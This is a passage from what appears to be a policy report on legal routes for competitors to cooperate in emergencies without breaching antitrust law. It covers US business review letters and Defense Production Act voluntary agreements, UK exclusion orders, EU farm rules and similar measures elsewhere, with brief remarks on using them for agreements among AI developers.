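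Companies can act on a general statement at once, without filing anything, but they have to decide for themselves whether it fits their plan. The saline wholesalers' plan to pool deliveries looks very much like one of the agencies' examples in the 2017 text. But agreeing on which wholesaler supplies which hospital might look like market allocation, and the Department promised in the same text to prosecute plain cases of that as a crime. With an individual letter, the wholesalers would at least know how officials saw the two parts of the plan together.

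### Is there a fast procedure in 2026?

As of early December 2026, neither agency appears to have an expedited procedure for emergencies in general. The COVID-19 instructions are still on the Department of Justice's website, but the agencies called that procedure temporary, and the Department limited it to public health efforts related to the coronavirus. The Department's *Disaster Recovery* page also still links to the expedited hurricane procedure, which covers only the aftermath of Katrina and Rita.

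In July 2026 Dina Kallay, a deputy assistant attorney general, revived the ordinary review letter programme, according to Morrison Foerster. Any company can apply, and the Department can answer an urgent request quickly, but it has not promised to do so. The agencies could create a new fast procedure without Congress, since they set up the last two by announcement. The new collaboration guidance they are considering could make some letters unnecessary.

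### Are the letters fast and strong enough?

In ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Madhavi Singh cites the pandemic letters as proof that the Department can work quickly. She recommends a business review for Project Glasswing, a group of more than 40 companies to which Anthropic gave exclusive access to a powerful AI model so they could find and fix security flaws. She argues that a letter would make a later case much less likely, though it would not rule one out, and could limit what the companies share. In *For COVID-19 Competitor Collaborations, DOJ Antitrust Division's "Business Review Letter"*, the law firm White & Case, which later represented the pork producers, called the protection easy to get and likely effective.

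Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* takes the opposite view. Its authors had drafted a proposal for legislation on the subject. The article argues that reviews often take months, while researchers who find a risk in one company's model may need to warn another company at once. It adds that a statement from a federal agency cannot stop private claimants or states from suing.

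Singh is right that months of delay are not inevitable, but all the fast letters came under a special procedure. The Department was quickest when federal agencies had asked for the cooperation and Department lawyers were already involved. The antibody manufacturers used the same procedure for a plan that no agency was directing, and they waited eight days even though they wanted to make more of a medicine the whole country needed. A week is a long time in some emergencies. The ACCC's median during the pandemic was two business days, and its decisions gave statutory protection.

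Delrahim also acknowledged in each of these letters that an expedited review is "necessarily less thorough" than an ordinary one. *DOJ Clears Big U.S. PPE Distributors to Cooperate* (Bloomberg Tax, 2020) raised the concern that companies in concentrated markets might find it easier to coordinate after the crisis because of the close relationships they had built during it. The promises to dissolve the arrangement and lock away documents reduce that risk, but employees will still know their counterparts at competing companies.

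Publicity could also be a problem. The Department publishes the request and its answer as soon as it replies, though companies can ask it to withhold supporting data. Publication did not harm mask distributors, but companies that wanted to keep a fuel shortage or a dangerous product flaw secret until they had dealt with it might be afraid to apply.

The letters would help least with an agreement to supply less. In these cases, Delrahim asked whether the cooperation would harm competition, and he could answer that it would probably get more goods to people or, in the hog case, not reduce the saleable supply. An agreement to withhold a product people want looks harmful to competition from the start, and according to Just Security, public safety arguments "do not fare well" even under the rule of reason.

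In their request for a review letter, the distributors told the Department that they were also looking into the Defense Production Act, which can give companies in a government-sponsored agreement a defence to antitrust claims. They described such additional protections as "vital" to keeping hospitals and patients supplied.

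## US voluntary agreements in war and emergency

The protection that the medical distributors wanted comes from section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the President powers over industry for national defence. Section 708 lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors. Unlike a business review letter, the agreement gives companies that follow it a defence against lawsuits and prosecutions under federal or state antitrust law. But companies cannot apply for an agreement, because only the government can start one, and during the pandemic that took months.

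### From assurances to certificates

In early 1941, before the United States entered the Second World War, the federal Office of Production Management wanted manufacturers to meet and plan arms production together, but many were afraid to. Time reported that the main obstacle was Thurman Arnold, the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, who distrusted meetings among competitors.

Attorney General Robert Jackson tried to settle the matter on 29 April 1941 in letters to two defence agencies. Hamilton reprints the main part in *Utilization of the Sherman Act and the Price Emergency*. An industry committee could collect information and make recommendations, but it could not set policy or press any company to comply. The defence agency would decide what it wanted and clear the general plan with the Justice Department. It would then send each company a written request, approved by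 the agency's general counsel. The Department promised not to prosecute companies that followed these requests in good faith. If a plan proved to be against the public interest and the companies carried on after a warning, the Department could still ask a court to stop it.

By early 1942, the army, the navy and the agencies for petroleum, coal, shipping and agriculture were all using the procedure. Some of the plans they cleared increased the supply of goods such as magnesite brick and pulp for explosives. Many others reduced supply, as when companies cut car production, curtailed some types of sheet steel and restricted the use of tin to save materials for the war.

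Jackson's promise bound only his own department, so a customer could still sue for triple damages. Congress addressed this risk on 11 June 1942, in section 12 of a law about small businesses (U.S. Congress (1942)). The chairman of the War Production Board could now certify to the Attorney General that something companies did, or refrained from doing, at his written request was "requisite to the prosecution of the war". Nobody could then start a federal antitrust case over it, criminal or civil.

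The chairman had to consult the Attorney General before issuing a certificate but did not need his approval. The law required no hearing, public comment or waiting period, so in principle the chairman could have issued a certificate in a day. The Attorney General had to publish every certificate, though not the details of the plan behind it, and report to Congress at least every 120 days. The chairman could withdraw a certificate at any time, but companies remained protected for what they had already done. Congress repealed the section in July 1947, according to the U.S. Code's *Section 1112* (2012).

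Hamilton, who ran the Antitrust Division's National Defense Section, worried that wartime cooperation would harm smaller companies. Just 56 corporations held about three-quarters of the war contracts by value. He quoted *The Economist*'s account of Britain, where the government had recruited its industrial controllers from the industries they controlled. According to that account, existing cartels gained the power of the state and then failed to produce enough tanks and aircraft until the government brought in outsiders.

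### The Korean War agreements

The Defense Production Act of 1950 revived the idea with a stronger check, requiring officials to get the Attorney General's approval before they asked companies to act together. *Antitrust Laws in National Emergency* (Abrams, 1952) lists the agreements the government had approved by early 1952. They included six pools of small manufacturers that bid jointly for defence contracts, and committees for 18 kinds of military equipment, from tanks to time fuses, in which contractors shared technical information and supplies. Oil companies also had permission to make up jointly for a shortage caused by the interruption of production in Iran.

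Two of the agreements restricted supply to civilians. Boston's newspapers agreed to limit the copies they sent to newsstands, because unsold papers wasted scarce newsprint. Banks agreed to make only loans that were necessary for defence or essential to the civilian economy. A banker unsure about a loan could ask a committee whether it would add to inflation, but could still make the loan whatever the committee said. Congress later barred the government from approving credit agreements after June 1952.

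These and the cuts in car production are better precedents for an agreement to hold back a product than any of the pandemic letters. The companies gave up sales they could have made, and the government approved because saving a scarce resource or restraining inflation mattered more. But none of the companies withheld a product because the product itself was dangerous.

Abrams, a Justice Department lawyer, also described serious failures of supervision. The Act provided for industry committees to advise the government, and the Department set rules for them in October 1950. Within five months, companies complained that committees met without a government chairman, wrote their own agendas and made decisions that belonged to officials. After hearings in the House of Representatives, the Department sent the defence agencies a list of 18 improper practices. Although these committees were not voluntary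 agreements, they brought together the same kinds of companies under the same kinds of official.

Congress wrote detailed safeguards into section 708 in 1975. The Justice Department said these largely matched its existing practice and that nobody had shown a need to put them in a statute. According to Cannon's *Enrolled Bill S. 1537* (1975), the White House file on the bill, the Defense Department expected the procedures to make agreements less effective and feared that the government could no longer plan before a threat appeared. The FTC supported the changes.

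| Procedure | Who approved | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney General's letters, 1941 | The defence agency, after clearing the general plan with the Justice Department | No prosecution by the Justice Department |
| Certificates, 1942–47 | The chairman of the War Production Board, after consulting the Attorney General | No federal antitrust case by anyone |
| Defense Production Act, as passed in 1950 | The responsible official, with the Attorney General's approval | Conduct did not break federal antitrust law |
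| Section 708 today | The sponsoring official and the Attorney General | A defence in federal and state cases, which companies must prove |

### How an agreement starts today

The text of section 708 in the U.S. Code sets out a long procedure:

1. The President finds a possible "direct threat to the national defense" or to the programmes that prepare for it. The President can delegate this power to officials whom the Senate has confirmed.
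2. The official consults the Attorney General and the FTC at least ten days before approaching any company, and gets the Attorney General's approval to hold talks.
3. The official's agency issues rules for developing and carrying out agreements, unless it already has them. The Attorney General must approve these too.
4. The agency announces a meeting in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, at least seven days ahead. The sponsoring official or a delegate chairs it, and representatives of the Attorney General and the FTC take part. Members of the public can submit their views, and can attend unless the subject is one that the law on open meetings allows officials to discuss in private. The agency keeps a word-for-word transcript.
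5. The sponsoring official certifies that the resulting agreement is necessary and sends a copy to Congress. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC, must find that no less anticompetitive agreement could reasonably achieve the purpose, and that it could not reasonably be achieved without an agreement. The agreement can take effect once the Attorney General has published this finding.
6. The participants adopt one or more plans of action, which set out the specific steps they will take. Each plan needs its own certificate and its own finding by the Attorney General.

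An agency that already has rules could hold its first meeting with companies about ten days after contacting the Attorney General, if it published the notice in the meantime. The law sets no minimum time for the later steps. An agency without rules would take longer, because it must normally accept public comments for at least 30 days and publish the final rules 30 days before they take effect. Section 709 lets it skip the comment period for temporary rules if it finds "urgent and compelling circumstances".

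In 2009, Congress added a shortcut for events that degrade or destroy critical infrastructure. If the President personally decides that an agreement is necessary to meet defence needs arising from such an event, the official does not have to consult the Attorney General and the FTC ten days in advance. The agency can also publish its rules and meeting notices as soon as circumstances allow. But the official still needs the Attorney General's approval to start talks, and the Attorney General must still make the final finding. The shortcut depends on an event that has already done damage, so it would be hard to use for a threat detected beforehand.

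The two saline wholesalers could not start this process themselves. They could ask the Department of Health and Human Services to sponsor an agreement, but officials would first have to connect a regional shortage with national defence. That might be possible, because the Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, but the flood might end before the first meeting took place.

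### The test for approval

The sponsoring official decides that the agreement is needed, and the Attorney General then asks whether a less restrictive agreement, or none at all, would achieve the same purpose. The Attorney General does not have to decide whether the agreement's benefits outweigh its harm to competition, as the ACCC does in an ordinary authorisation of a cartel, so a very harmful agreement could pass if no less harmful option would work.

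The wording also leaves more room for restrictions on supply than it once did. Until 2009, an agreement had to be intended to help defend the country through preparedness programmes and "the expansion of productive capacity and supply". Congress replaced this with "national defense". The section's title still mentions expanding production, and a court might take some notice of that, but the President no longer has to show that an agreement will increase production.

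### Running the agreement

Once an agreement is in force, a federal employee must attend every meeting the participants hold to carry it out. The participants keep records, which the sponsoring agency, the Justice Department and the FTC can inspect. The participants must be reasonably representative of their industry, so that a few large companies cannot use an agreement to exclude the rest.

An agreement or plan lasts for five years, and the sponsoring official and the Attorney General can renew it for five more by repeating the certificate and the finding. Either can change or end it at any time after consulting the other and the FTC. The companies keep their protection for what they did before the change but immediately lose it for anything they do afterwards. As in Australia, they might have to undo a shared delivery network at short notice.

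### The antitrust defence

Under the 1942 law, nobody could start a case over conduct that a certificate covered. Section 708 is weaker, because claimants can still sue. The companies then have to prove in court that:

- they acted to develop or carry out an agreement that the government had initiated
- the government authorised and actively supervised the agreement
- what they did was specified in the approved agreement or plan, or fell within its scope
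- they followed the agreement's terms and all the rules.

Suppose the Department did sponsor an agreement for the saline wholesalers, with a plan that gave the first deliveries to hospitals with intensive care units. A smaller hospital that had to cancel operations might sue both wholesalers for dividing up their customers. The wholesalers could win by producing the plan, the minutes and evidence that an official had supervised the deliveries. The defence would not cover a surcharge they had agreed by telephone, because it was not in the plan. They might also lose protection for anything they did at a planning meeting held without a federal employee present.

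A claimant can also defeat the defence by showing that the companies acted "for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws". From 1975 until Congress removed the requirement in 1991, companies instead had to show that they had acted in good faith. Officials had warned in 1975 that this would complicate lawsuits and discourage companies from taking part.

Companies are protected while they negotiate an agreement, before it is approved, as long as the government initiated and supervised the talks. Australia's interim authorisation does not protect companies at this stage.

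Section 708 also provides a defence against claims for breach of contract. If one of the wholesalers had promised its saline to a clinic but sent it to a hospital under an emergency plan, it could cite the plan in its defence if the clinic sued. It would still have to do what it could to limit the clinic's losses.

The current wording of section 708 leaves some doubt about whether the defence covers agreements to stop doing something. The 1942 law and the 1975 version of section 708 expressly protected omissions as well as acts. Since 1991, the defence has applied to "any action taken" to develop or carry out an agreement. A company that halted production under an approved plan would have a good argument that halting was itself an action, because the rules on ending an agreement still refer to the protection of "any act or omission". A careful lawyer would still want the plan to describe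 the halt as a step that each participant must take.

### Oil for Europe, 1956–57

Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal, the main route for Middle Eastern oil to Europe, on 26 July 1956. Fifteen days later, the American government and oil companies had a plan of action for an interruption in supply. They could work this quickly because the companies already belonged to a voluntary agreement on foreign oil, with a standing committee to run it.

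The plan set up a Middle East Emergency Committee of 15 American companies. After Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt in the autumn, the canal and an important pipeline from Iraq closed. Attorney General Herbert Brownell reluctantly accepted that the companies should pool their resources, although he said the scheme had features he "might well deem objectionable in other circumstances". *U.S. To Help Europe Make Up Oil Loss* (N.Z. Press Association, 15 November), which reported his position, also reported that there were too few tankers to meet Western Europe's needs. The government was still waiting for United Nations forces to stabilise the region before it went ahead. By early December, France had only enough oil for about two months, according to Time's *OIL* (1956).

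The government amended the plan on Friday 30 November, and Brownell approved the new version on Monday 3 December. The committee then coordinated shipments with a series of European industry groups, and a federal official approved its activities each time to keep them within the agreement. These dates come from Finlay's *Letter From the Manager of the Government Relations Department, Standard Oil Company*, written in 1967, when another Middle East war threatened supplies. Finlay wanted the government to use the same committee again, and said the company's lawyers knew of no other legal way for American oil companies to cooperate effectively without a new law.

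The companies made up most of Europe's lost supply by the spring of 1957. But in January Humble Oil, a subsidiary of Standard Oil of New Jersey, had raised the price it paid for American crude oil, and other companies soon followed. Congress held hearings on whether the industry was exploiting the emergency. In 1958 a federal grand jury indicted 29 oil companies for conspiring to raise prices. A federal judge in Tulsa acquitted them in 1960 for lack of evidence.

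The agreement covered foreign supply, so it would have been a poor defence to a charge of fixing domestic prices. The companies won because the government could not prove that they had conspired. But several of them had spent the winter in government-sponsored meetings with their competitors, which made it easy to suspect that they had also discussed matters other than tankers. Companies in an approved agreement can still spend years defending what they did alongside it.

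Since 1976, a separate section of the U.S. Code has provided the only procedure for oil companies to make voluntary agreements that carry out the international energy programme's emergency measures.

### The pandemic agreement of 2020

On 27 March 2020, President Trump delegated his section 708 powers for COVID-19 to the secretaries of health and homeland security. FEMA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, took charge of preparing an agreement on making and distributing medical supplies. It could use its existing rules for voluntary agreements.

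FEMA announced the first public meeting in May. The agreement took effect in August, and the first plan of action, on protective equipment such as masks and gowns, followed in December. The companies waited about seven months from the first notice for a plan they could carry out with the full defence. Plans for other medical supplies came in 2021.

| Step | Date | Time since the delegation of powers |
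|---|---|---|
| President delegates his powers | 27 March 2020 | |
| Business review letter to the five distributors | 4 April 2020 | 8 days |
| FEMA announces the first meeting | May 2020 | Under 2 months |
| Agreement takes effect | August 2020 | Under 5 months |
| First plan of action | December 2020 | Over 8 months |

The spring airlift of masks and gowns went ahead without the voluntary agreement, relying on the review letter and close federal direction. The agreement was more useful as preparation for later shortages. The legal waiting periods accounted for only a few weeks of the delay. Officials spent most of the time drafting, consulting and reviewing, even though they were responding to a national emergency.

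### The nuclear fuel consortium

The most recent agreement mainly addresses US dependence on foreign suppliers for much of its enriched uranium, rather than a sudden emergency. In May 2025, an executive order directed the Secretary of Energy to seek voluntary agreements with American nuclear companies. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Establish New Consortium for Nuclear Fuel Supply Chain* (2025) announced the consortium on 22 August. A draft agreement followed on 17 November, with one week for public comment, according to the department's *DPA Consortium Voluntary Agreement Open for Public Comment* (2025).

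On 23 April 2026, after consulting the FTC, the Justice Department published its approval of an updated agreement and several plans of action. According to the findings in the Federal Register (2026), the aim is to have enough domestic fuel capacity to keep existing and future reactors running reliably. The same day, the Department of Energy (2026) launched a campaign called "Nuclear Dominance — 3 by 33" to carry out the consortium's work. The approvals came eight months after the Department of Energy announced the consortium and eleven months after the executive order.

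The consortium's companies can now plan together under the plans the Justice Department has approved. Any new plan will need another review before it takes effect, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE consortium begins new initiative aimed at growing fuel cycle*. It is too early to tell whether the consortium will produce more fuel.

The case suggests that the Defense Department need not have worried in 1975 about planning ahead. The government treated long-term dependence on foreign uranium as a possible direct threat to national defence, even though no reactor had run out of fuel. A future President could probably justify agreements on many other slow-moving risks in the same way.

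### Ships promised in advance

In shipping, the government has dealt with the delay by making agreements before it needs them. The FTC gives the example of a section 708 agreement to make ships, services and facilities available to the Defense Department in a military emergency. The Maritime Administration, part of the Department of Transportation, sponsors one such agreement for cargo ships, the Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement, and another for tankers. As early as 1951, the government approved a plan under which tanker owners would each contribute a share of their capacity when the Defense Department needed it.

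Shipping companies join the agreement in peacetime and commit part of their capacity. They can also agree with the government on how to plan routes and share cargo jointly. If war breaks out, the government activates the agreement in stages, according to how many ships it needs. Officials and lawyers finish the slow work of consulting, drafting and reviewing beforehand, so the companies do not have to wait for it in a crisis.

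The Suez committee benefited from the same kind of preparation. Officials and companies still had to write a plan for the canal, but the standing agreement had already given them an approved organisation, so they could add the plan in just over two weeks. In 2020, FEMA had rules but no suitable agreement, and it took months to make one. A standing agreement works best when people can foresee roughly what they will need. The navy knows that a war overseas will require ships, even if it does not know where the war will be. Officials would find it harder to write a useful agreement for a danger they could describe only vaguely, although AI developers could try.

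### Has the Act expired?

Most of the Defense Production Act has always been temporary, so Congress has to keep renewing it. The latest renewal known to have covered the whole Act, in December 2025, ran until 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). A bill before Congress, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act for five years and change several provisions (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Palmer proposed a simple extension to 2031 (*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026).

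It is unclear whether Congress renewed the Act in time. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that a stopgap law signed in early September funds the government until 11 December 2026 and extends some programmes, but the article does not list the Defense Production Act among them.

Section 708 stays in force even if the Act lapses. An earlier edition of the same briefing, the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), lists it as one of four sections that the expiry clause does not cover. This exception avoids a problem that arose when the whole Act lapsed on 30 November 1975. Officials doubted whether existing voluntary agreements were still valid, and Congress had to pass a second bill to cover the gap.

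A lapse would still cause some difficulty because the four exceptions do not include section 709, which lets agencies issue temporary rules without waiting for comments, or the Act's broad definition of "national defense". The loss of section 709 would affect an agency with existing rules, such as FEMA, less than one that had to write them. Without the definition, officials starting a new agreement during a lapse might also face an argument about what the term meant.

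### Proposals to use the Act for AI

As of early December 2026, no official appears to have proposed a section 708 agreement among AI developers. Some writers on AI policy have suggested that leading companies could use the section to agree on limits legally, and others have discussed the rest of the Act. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, calls the Act one of the most important potential tools for governing AI.

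The government has already applied other parts of the Act to AI. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the Biden administration used the Act to require developers to report on model training and safety test results, under an executive order that has since been rescinded. Each company could comply without coordinating with its competitors.

A Lawfare article questions whether the Act would let a President force companies to submit their models for vetting, because a legal basis would be hard to find if a model had little direct connection with a specific defence programme or the industrial base. This objection is weaker for a voluntary agreement, which no company would be compelled to join. But an official would still need to find a possible direct threat to national defence. That would be easier for a model that could help someone attack power grids or build biological weapons than for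 one that posed a more general risk.

People who want antitrust protection for AI companies have mostly asked Congress for new legislation. The proposal in Just Security would allow companies to work together, which they are not currently doing, against threats such as foreign competitors copying their models. In June 2026, Latta (2026) offered an amendment in the House with a separate antitrust exemption covering AI. Companies would not get the exemption if the Attorney General or the FTC found them to be acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition. Under section 708, a similar finding could end an agreement but would not by itself remove protection for what companies had already done.

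### Orders instead of agreements

Abrams wrote that defence agencies during the Korean War could often get the same result by issuing an order as by arranging a voluntary agreement. An order often protected companies better and removed the need for competitors to agree on anything. The Antitrust Division advised agencies to consider an order first.

Section 707 of the Act, which is also exempt from expiry, still supports this advice. A company is not liable for damages or penalties that result from obeying a rule or order made under the Act, even if a court later finds the rule or order invalid. The company does not have to prove that an official attended the right meetings or that its conduct fell within a plan. But section 707 protects companies only when another part of the Act gives the government power to issue the order. The main powers of this kind, which let the President prioritise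 defence contracts and allocate materials, expire unless Congress renews them.

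## Government orders that suspend competition law for a sector

A government can suspend the competition rules that stop companies from acting together, instead of ordering the companies to act. It does this with an exclusion order, which temporarily excludes a specified kind of agreement from competition law. A minister or legislature makes the decision, so companies do not need the competition authority's approval. British ministers made eight of these orders in 2020 and 2021.

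### The British power

The main British rule against anticompetitive agreements, the Chapter I prohibition, closely follows Article 101. The *Competition Act 1998* lets the Secretary of State (the responsible minister) exclude a single agreement, or every agreement of a particular description, from the prohibition. The minister must be satisfied that there are "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". An order can also treat the prohibition as never having applied, which protects companies' past conduct.

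This test leaves more to the minister's judgement than most of the others. The minister does not have to find that the benefits outweigh the harm, which the ACCC must do in an ordinary cartel authorisation, and the cooperation does not have to increase output, which the European Commission's COVID-19 framework required. An agreement to hold back supply could therefore qualify if the minister thought the reasons were strong enough.

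Parliament normally becomes involved only after the minister has signed the order. The order then becomes law without a vote, though either House can annul it.

The saline wholesalers could not apply for an order as they could for an Australian authorisation. They would have to persuade a minister that a shortage in one region was exceptional. But they would not have to connect the shortage with national defence, as they would in the United States, and the minister could make an order for their agreement alone.

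### Supermarkets, hospitals, ferries and milk

In March 2020, British supermarkets asked whether they could legally work together to keep food in supply. The government announced on 19 March that it would relax competition law for them, according to Bristows' *COVID-19* (2020). A minister signed the order to do so on 27 March, and it took effect the next day.

British supermarkets waited nine days from the announcement to the law, whereas Australian supermarkets had waited only three days for interim authorisation. However, the British order covered agreements made since 1 March, so it also protected supermarkets that had acted before it became law. At the time, the ACCC could not authorise agreements retrospectively.

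*The Competition Act 1998 (Groceries) (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2020* (2020) listed what competitors could do together:

- limit how much of a product each customer could buy
- reduce the range of products on sale
- close shops temporarily or change their opening hours
- share staff and premises, and tell each other about daily stocks and shortages
- give priority to critical workers and vulnerable customers, and to areas likely to run short.

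Warehouse and delivery companies had a shorter list of permitted activities, which included sharing details of spare storage and vehicles. Nobody could share information about costs or prices.

Several of these activities restrict what customers can buy. But an agreement qualified only if its purpose was to prevent or reduce disruption to the supply of groceries caused by the virus. Selling fewer kinds of pasta, for instance, can help a factory make more pasta overall. An agreement between two supermarkets to close neighbouring shops to save money would not have qualified.

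The government made two other orders on 27 March. One let public and private health providers in England pool their capacity, and the other let ferry companies coordinate crossings of the Solent, the strait between the Isle of Wight and the mainland. The government made a similar order for health providers in Wales on 17 April.

Cafés and restaurants had closed, leaving farmers with milk they could not sell. The dairy order of 30 April let dairy companies cooperate to deal with the fall in demand, including by temporarily reducing production. It applied from 1 April.

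### Tell the minister afterwards

Under the groceries order, companies had 14 days after making an agreement to notify the minister. They had to give the names of the parties, the date, the products concerned and a description of what they had agreed. The minister published a register of these agreements but did not have to approve them.

If a similar order covered medical supplies, the saline wholesalers could agree on Monday night, start deliveries on Tuesday and notify the minister the following week. Notification was a condition of the exclusion, so companies that failed to notify could face an ordinary cartel case.

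The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Competition Act 1998 (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusions)* (2020) explains that the orders were meant to minimise the risk of legal action by third parties as well as by the Competition and Markets Authority, the British regulator. They therefore gave statutory protection, but only under British law. Until the UK's transition out of the European Union ended at the close of 2020, an agreement that affected trade with EU countries also had to comply with Article 101.

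### Parliament objects to the off switch

The first orders let the minister end the exclusion by publishing a notice at least 28 days in advance. The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments, a parliamentary committee that checks whether ministers have the legal power to make their orders, doubted that this was lawful. Parliament had let ministers suspend the law by making an order but had not said they could restore it with a notice.

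The department replied that deciding when the disruption had ended was a small administrative matter. The committee disagreed in its *Thirteenth Report of Session 2019–21* (2020): "Turning legislation on and off is a legislative function." It said the length of the competition law suspension was central to the dairy order.

The government conceded, and from 25 September 2020 ministers could end the remaining exclusions only by making another order. The department also promised to keep the 28 days' notice. The change came too late for the dairy order, which had expired on 1 August.

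| Exclusion order | Made | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| Groceries | 27 March 2020 | 8 October 2020 |
| Health services in England | 27 March 2020 | 29 July 2021 |
| Solent ferries | 27 March 2020 | 29 July 2021 |
| Health services in Wales | 17 April 2020 | 29 July 2021 |
| Dairy | 30 April 2020 | 1 August 2020 |
| Groceries (second order) | 17 December 2020 | 31 March 2021 |
| Carbon dioxide | 20 October 2021 | 31 January 2022 |

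The later dates come partly from *The Competition Act 1998 (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusions) (Revocations) Order 2021* (2021). The government ended the first groceries order when its contracts to deliver food to people shielding from the virus ran out. Ten weeks later it made a second, which took effect on 11 January 2021, according to *The Competition Act 1998 (Groceries) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2020* (2020). The second order came into force 25 days after the minister signed it, compared with one day for the first.

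### A fuel plan prepared in advance

Britain can suspend competition law for fuel companies much faster, because it has already done the legal work. After a fuel crisis in September 2000, the government drew up an agreement with the oil industry on how to supply fuel in an emergency. The companies took it to the Office of Fair Trading, the regulator at the time, which found in *Supply of oil fuels in an emergency* (2001) that the agreement restricted competition but deserved an individual exemption. The decision came in October 2001, more than a year after the crisis.

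A minister later replaced this kind of individual approval with a standing order. *The Competition Act 1998 (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2012* (2012) covers any agreement between the government and fuel companies about distributing fuel during a significant disruption, or the threat of one. The companies can use the agreement only after the Secretary of State decides that there is a disruption, and only while the disruption lasts. While the agreement is active, the order also protects any further agreements the companies make to carry it out.

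The government used this arrangement, called the Downstream Oil Protocol, in September 2021, when a shortage of lorry drivers and a rush of customers left some filling stations without petrol. Kwasi Kwarteng, the business secretary, agreed to activate it on the evening of Sunday 26 September after meeting fuel executives, according to the government's *Statement following meeting between the Business Secretary and fuel industry*. The companies could then share information and send fuel first to the places that needed it most. Simmons & Simmons' *Panic at the pumps* points out that Kwarteng did not need new legislation.

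As with the American sealift agreements, the speed came from preparation. Part of the committee's later complaint about notices does not apply to the 2012 order, because the order stays in force throughout and the companies' agreement with the government determines when the exemption applies.

### Carbon dioxide, and a promise of protection

Nobody had prepared a competition law exclusion for carbon dioxide. CF Fertilisers, the main British supplier, stopped production on 15 September 2021 because natural gas had become too expensive, according to Air Liquide's *Notification to the Department for Business Energy and Industrial Strategy* (2021). Food companies, hospitals and nuclear plants needed carbon dioxide. On 21 September the government agreed to cover CF's losses for three weeks. It told CF and its three distributors, Air Liquide, BOC and Nippon Gases, to find their own solution in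 that time.

The four companies needed a price that would make production worthwhile. From 30 September to 12 October, they could discuss prices, quantities, contract lengths and customer names. Competitors are rarely allowed to share this kind of information, even in an emergency. The first groceries order, for example, did not allow any sharing of costs or prices.

These talks went ahead before the law had changed. In its news release *Agreement reached to ensure supplies of CO2 to businesses*, the government said that Kwarteng had "temporarily exempted parts of the CO2 industry" the week before, but he had only announced that he would. A minister signed the order on 20 October, after the talks had finished, and it took effect on 15 November.

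*The Competition Act 1998 (Carbon Dioxide) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2021* (2021) then treated the prohibition as never having applied to the talks. Any resulting contract had to end by 31 January 2022. Until then, the distributors could also share stock details and decide together where to send supplies, but could not discuss prices for this purpose. The companies still had to notify their agreements. Nippon Gases did so on 26 November and Air Liquide on 29 November, the last day allowed.

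For about six weeks, the companies had relied on a minister's promise of protection. This was probably safe, since the government had asked for the talks and was helping to pay for production. But if the minister had resigned, or Parliament had annulled the order, the companies would have had to defend discussions about prices without that protection.

### Permission for Europe's farmers to produce less

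European farm law gives the clearest emergency permission to restrict supply. Article 222 of Regulation 1308/2013, the main EU law on agricultural markets, lets the Commission suspend Article 101's prohibition during a "severe imbalance" in a market for agreements among farmers, their associations and recognised industry bodies. The agreements must aim strictly to stabilise the sector and must not undermine the EU's internal market. Farmers can agree to withdraw produce from sale, give it away, store it or plan production together for up to six months, and the Commission can allow up to six more.

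The Commission used this power on 30 April 2020, when restaurants and garden centres had closed across Europe. It let dairy farmers plan how much milk to produce for six months from 1 April. Potato growers could withdraw potatoes from the market, store them, process them or plan production. Growers of flowers and other live plants could also withdraw their products and plan production. Participants had to notify their national authorities, and the Commission said it would watch consumer prices.

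The Commission could treat farmers more leniently than medicine makers because the EU treaty lets lawmakers decide how far competition rules apply to agriculture. Car makers or software companies could not ask for the same treatment unless the EU passed a law for them, and the treaty gives lawmakers less freedom to do that outside farming.

In France, the dairy industry body CNIEL set up a fund to pay farmers who cut their April milk deliveries by between 2% and 5%. It is unclear how much the European permissions reduced supply overall. The Commission had allowed similar agreements among dairy farmers in 2016, with little apparent take-up. Article 222 permits farmers to cut production but does not require them to, and a farmer who does not cut production still gets the higher price.

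Article 222 is a better precedent for holding back a product than the American letter about hogs, because it allowed farmers to withdraw food that was still fit to sell. But its aim was to stop prices collapsing when demand fell, and the food was not dangerous. The Commission never had to consider whether the public would be better off without a product that customers wanted.

### Norway, South Africa and New Zealand

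Norway's government gave transport companies a three-month exemption in March 2020. It was mainly meant to let the airlines SAS and Norwegian coordinate their flights so that essential routes would keep running when few people were travelling.

On 19 March 2020, four days after the government declared a national disaster, South Africa's trade minister issued a block exemption (one that covers a whole category of agreements) for healthcare. He soon issued others for banks, shopping centre landlords and hotels. The healthcare exemption applied to cooperation that the health department requested and coordinated, so the government kept some control over what companies did under it.

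New Zealand temporarily let its competition regulator, not a minister, grant interim authorisations. The ACCC, Australia's competition regulator, understood that no company asked for one. By the time the power existed, companies may have found other ways to manage or may no longer have needed to cooperate.

### The war in the Middle East

Britain does not appear to have made a new exclusion order because of the 2026 conflict. It may not have needed one for fuel, since the 2012 order was designed for this kind of disruption.

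When carbon dioxide supplies came under threat again, the government directed a single company, Ensus, to restart production at its Teesside plant. Chris McDonald (2026), a British business minister, told Parliament that the government had given the direction on 26 March and that the carbon dioxide would go to food companies, healthcare and other essential users. Competitors did not have to agree on anything, so the direction did not depend on suspending competition law. Australia combined the two approaches that year. A minister declared the emergency, and the regulator decided what companies could do.

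### Should ministers decide?

Ministers are better placed than a competition regulator to make some of these decisions. A regulator can estimate what a price agreement will cost customers, but it has no special knowledge of how much carbon dioxide a nuclear plant needs. Ministers can also commit public money, as they did for CF Fertilisers, and they have to answer to Parliament if a decision turns out badly.

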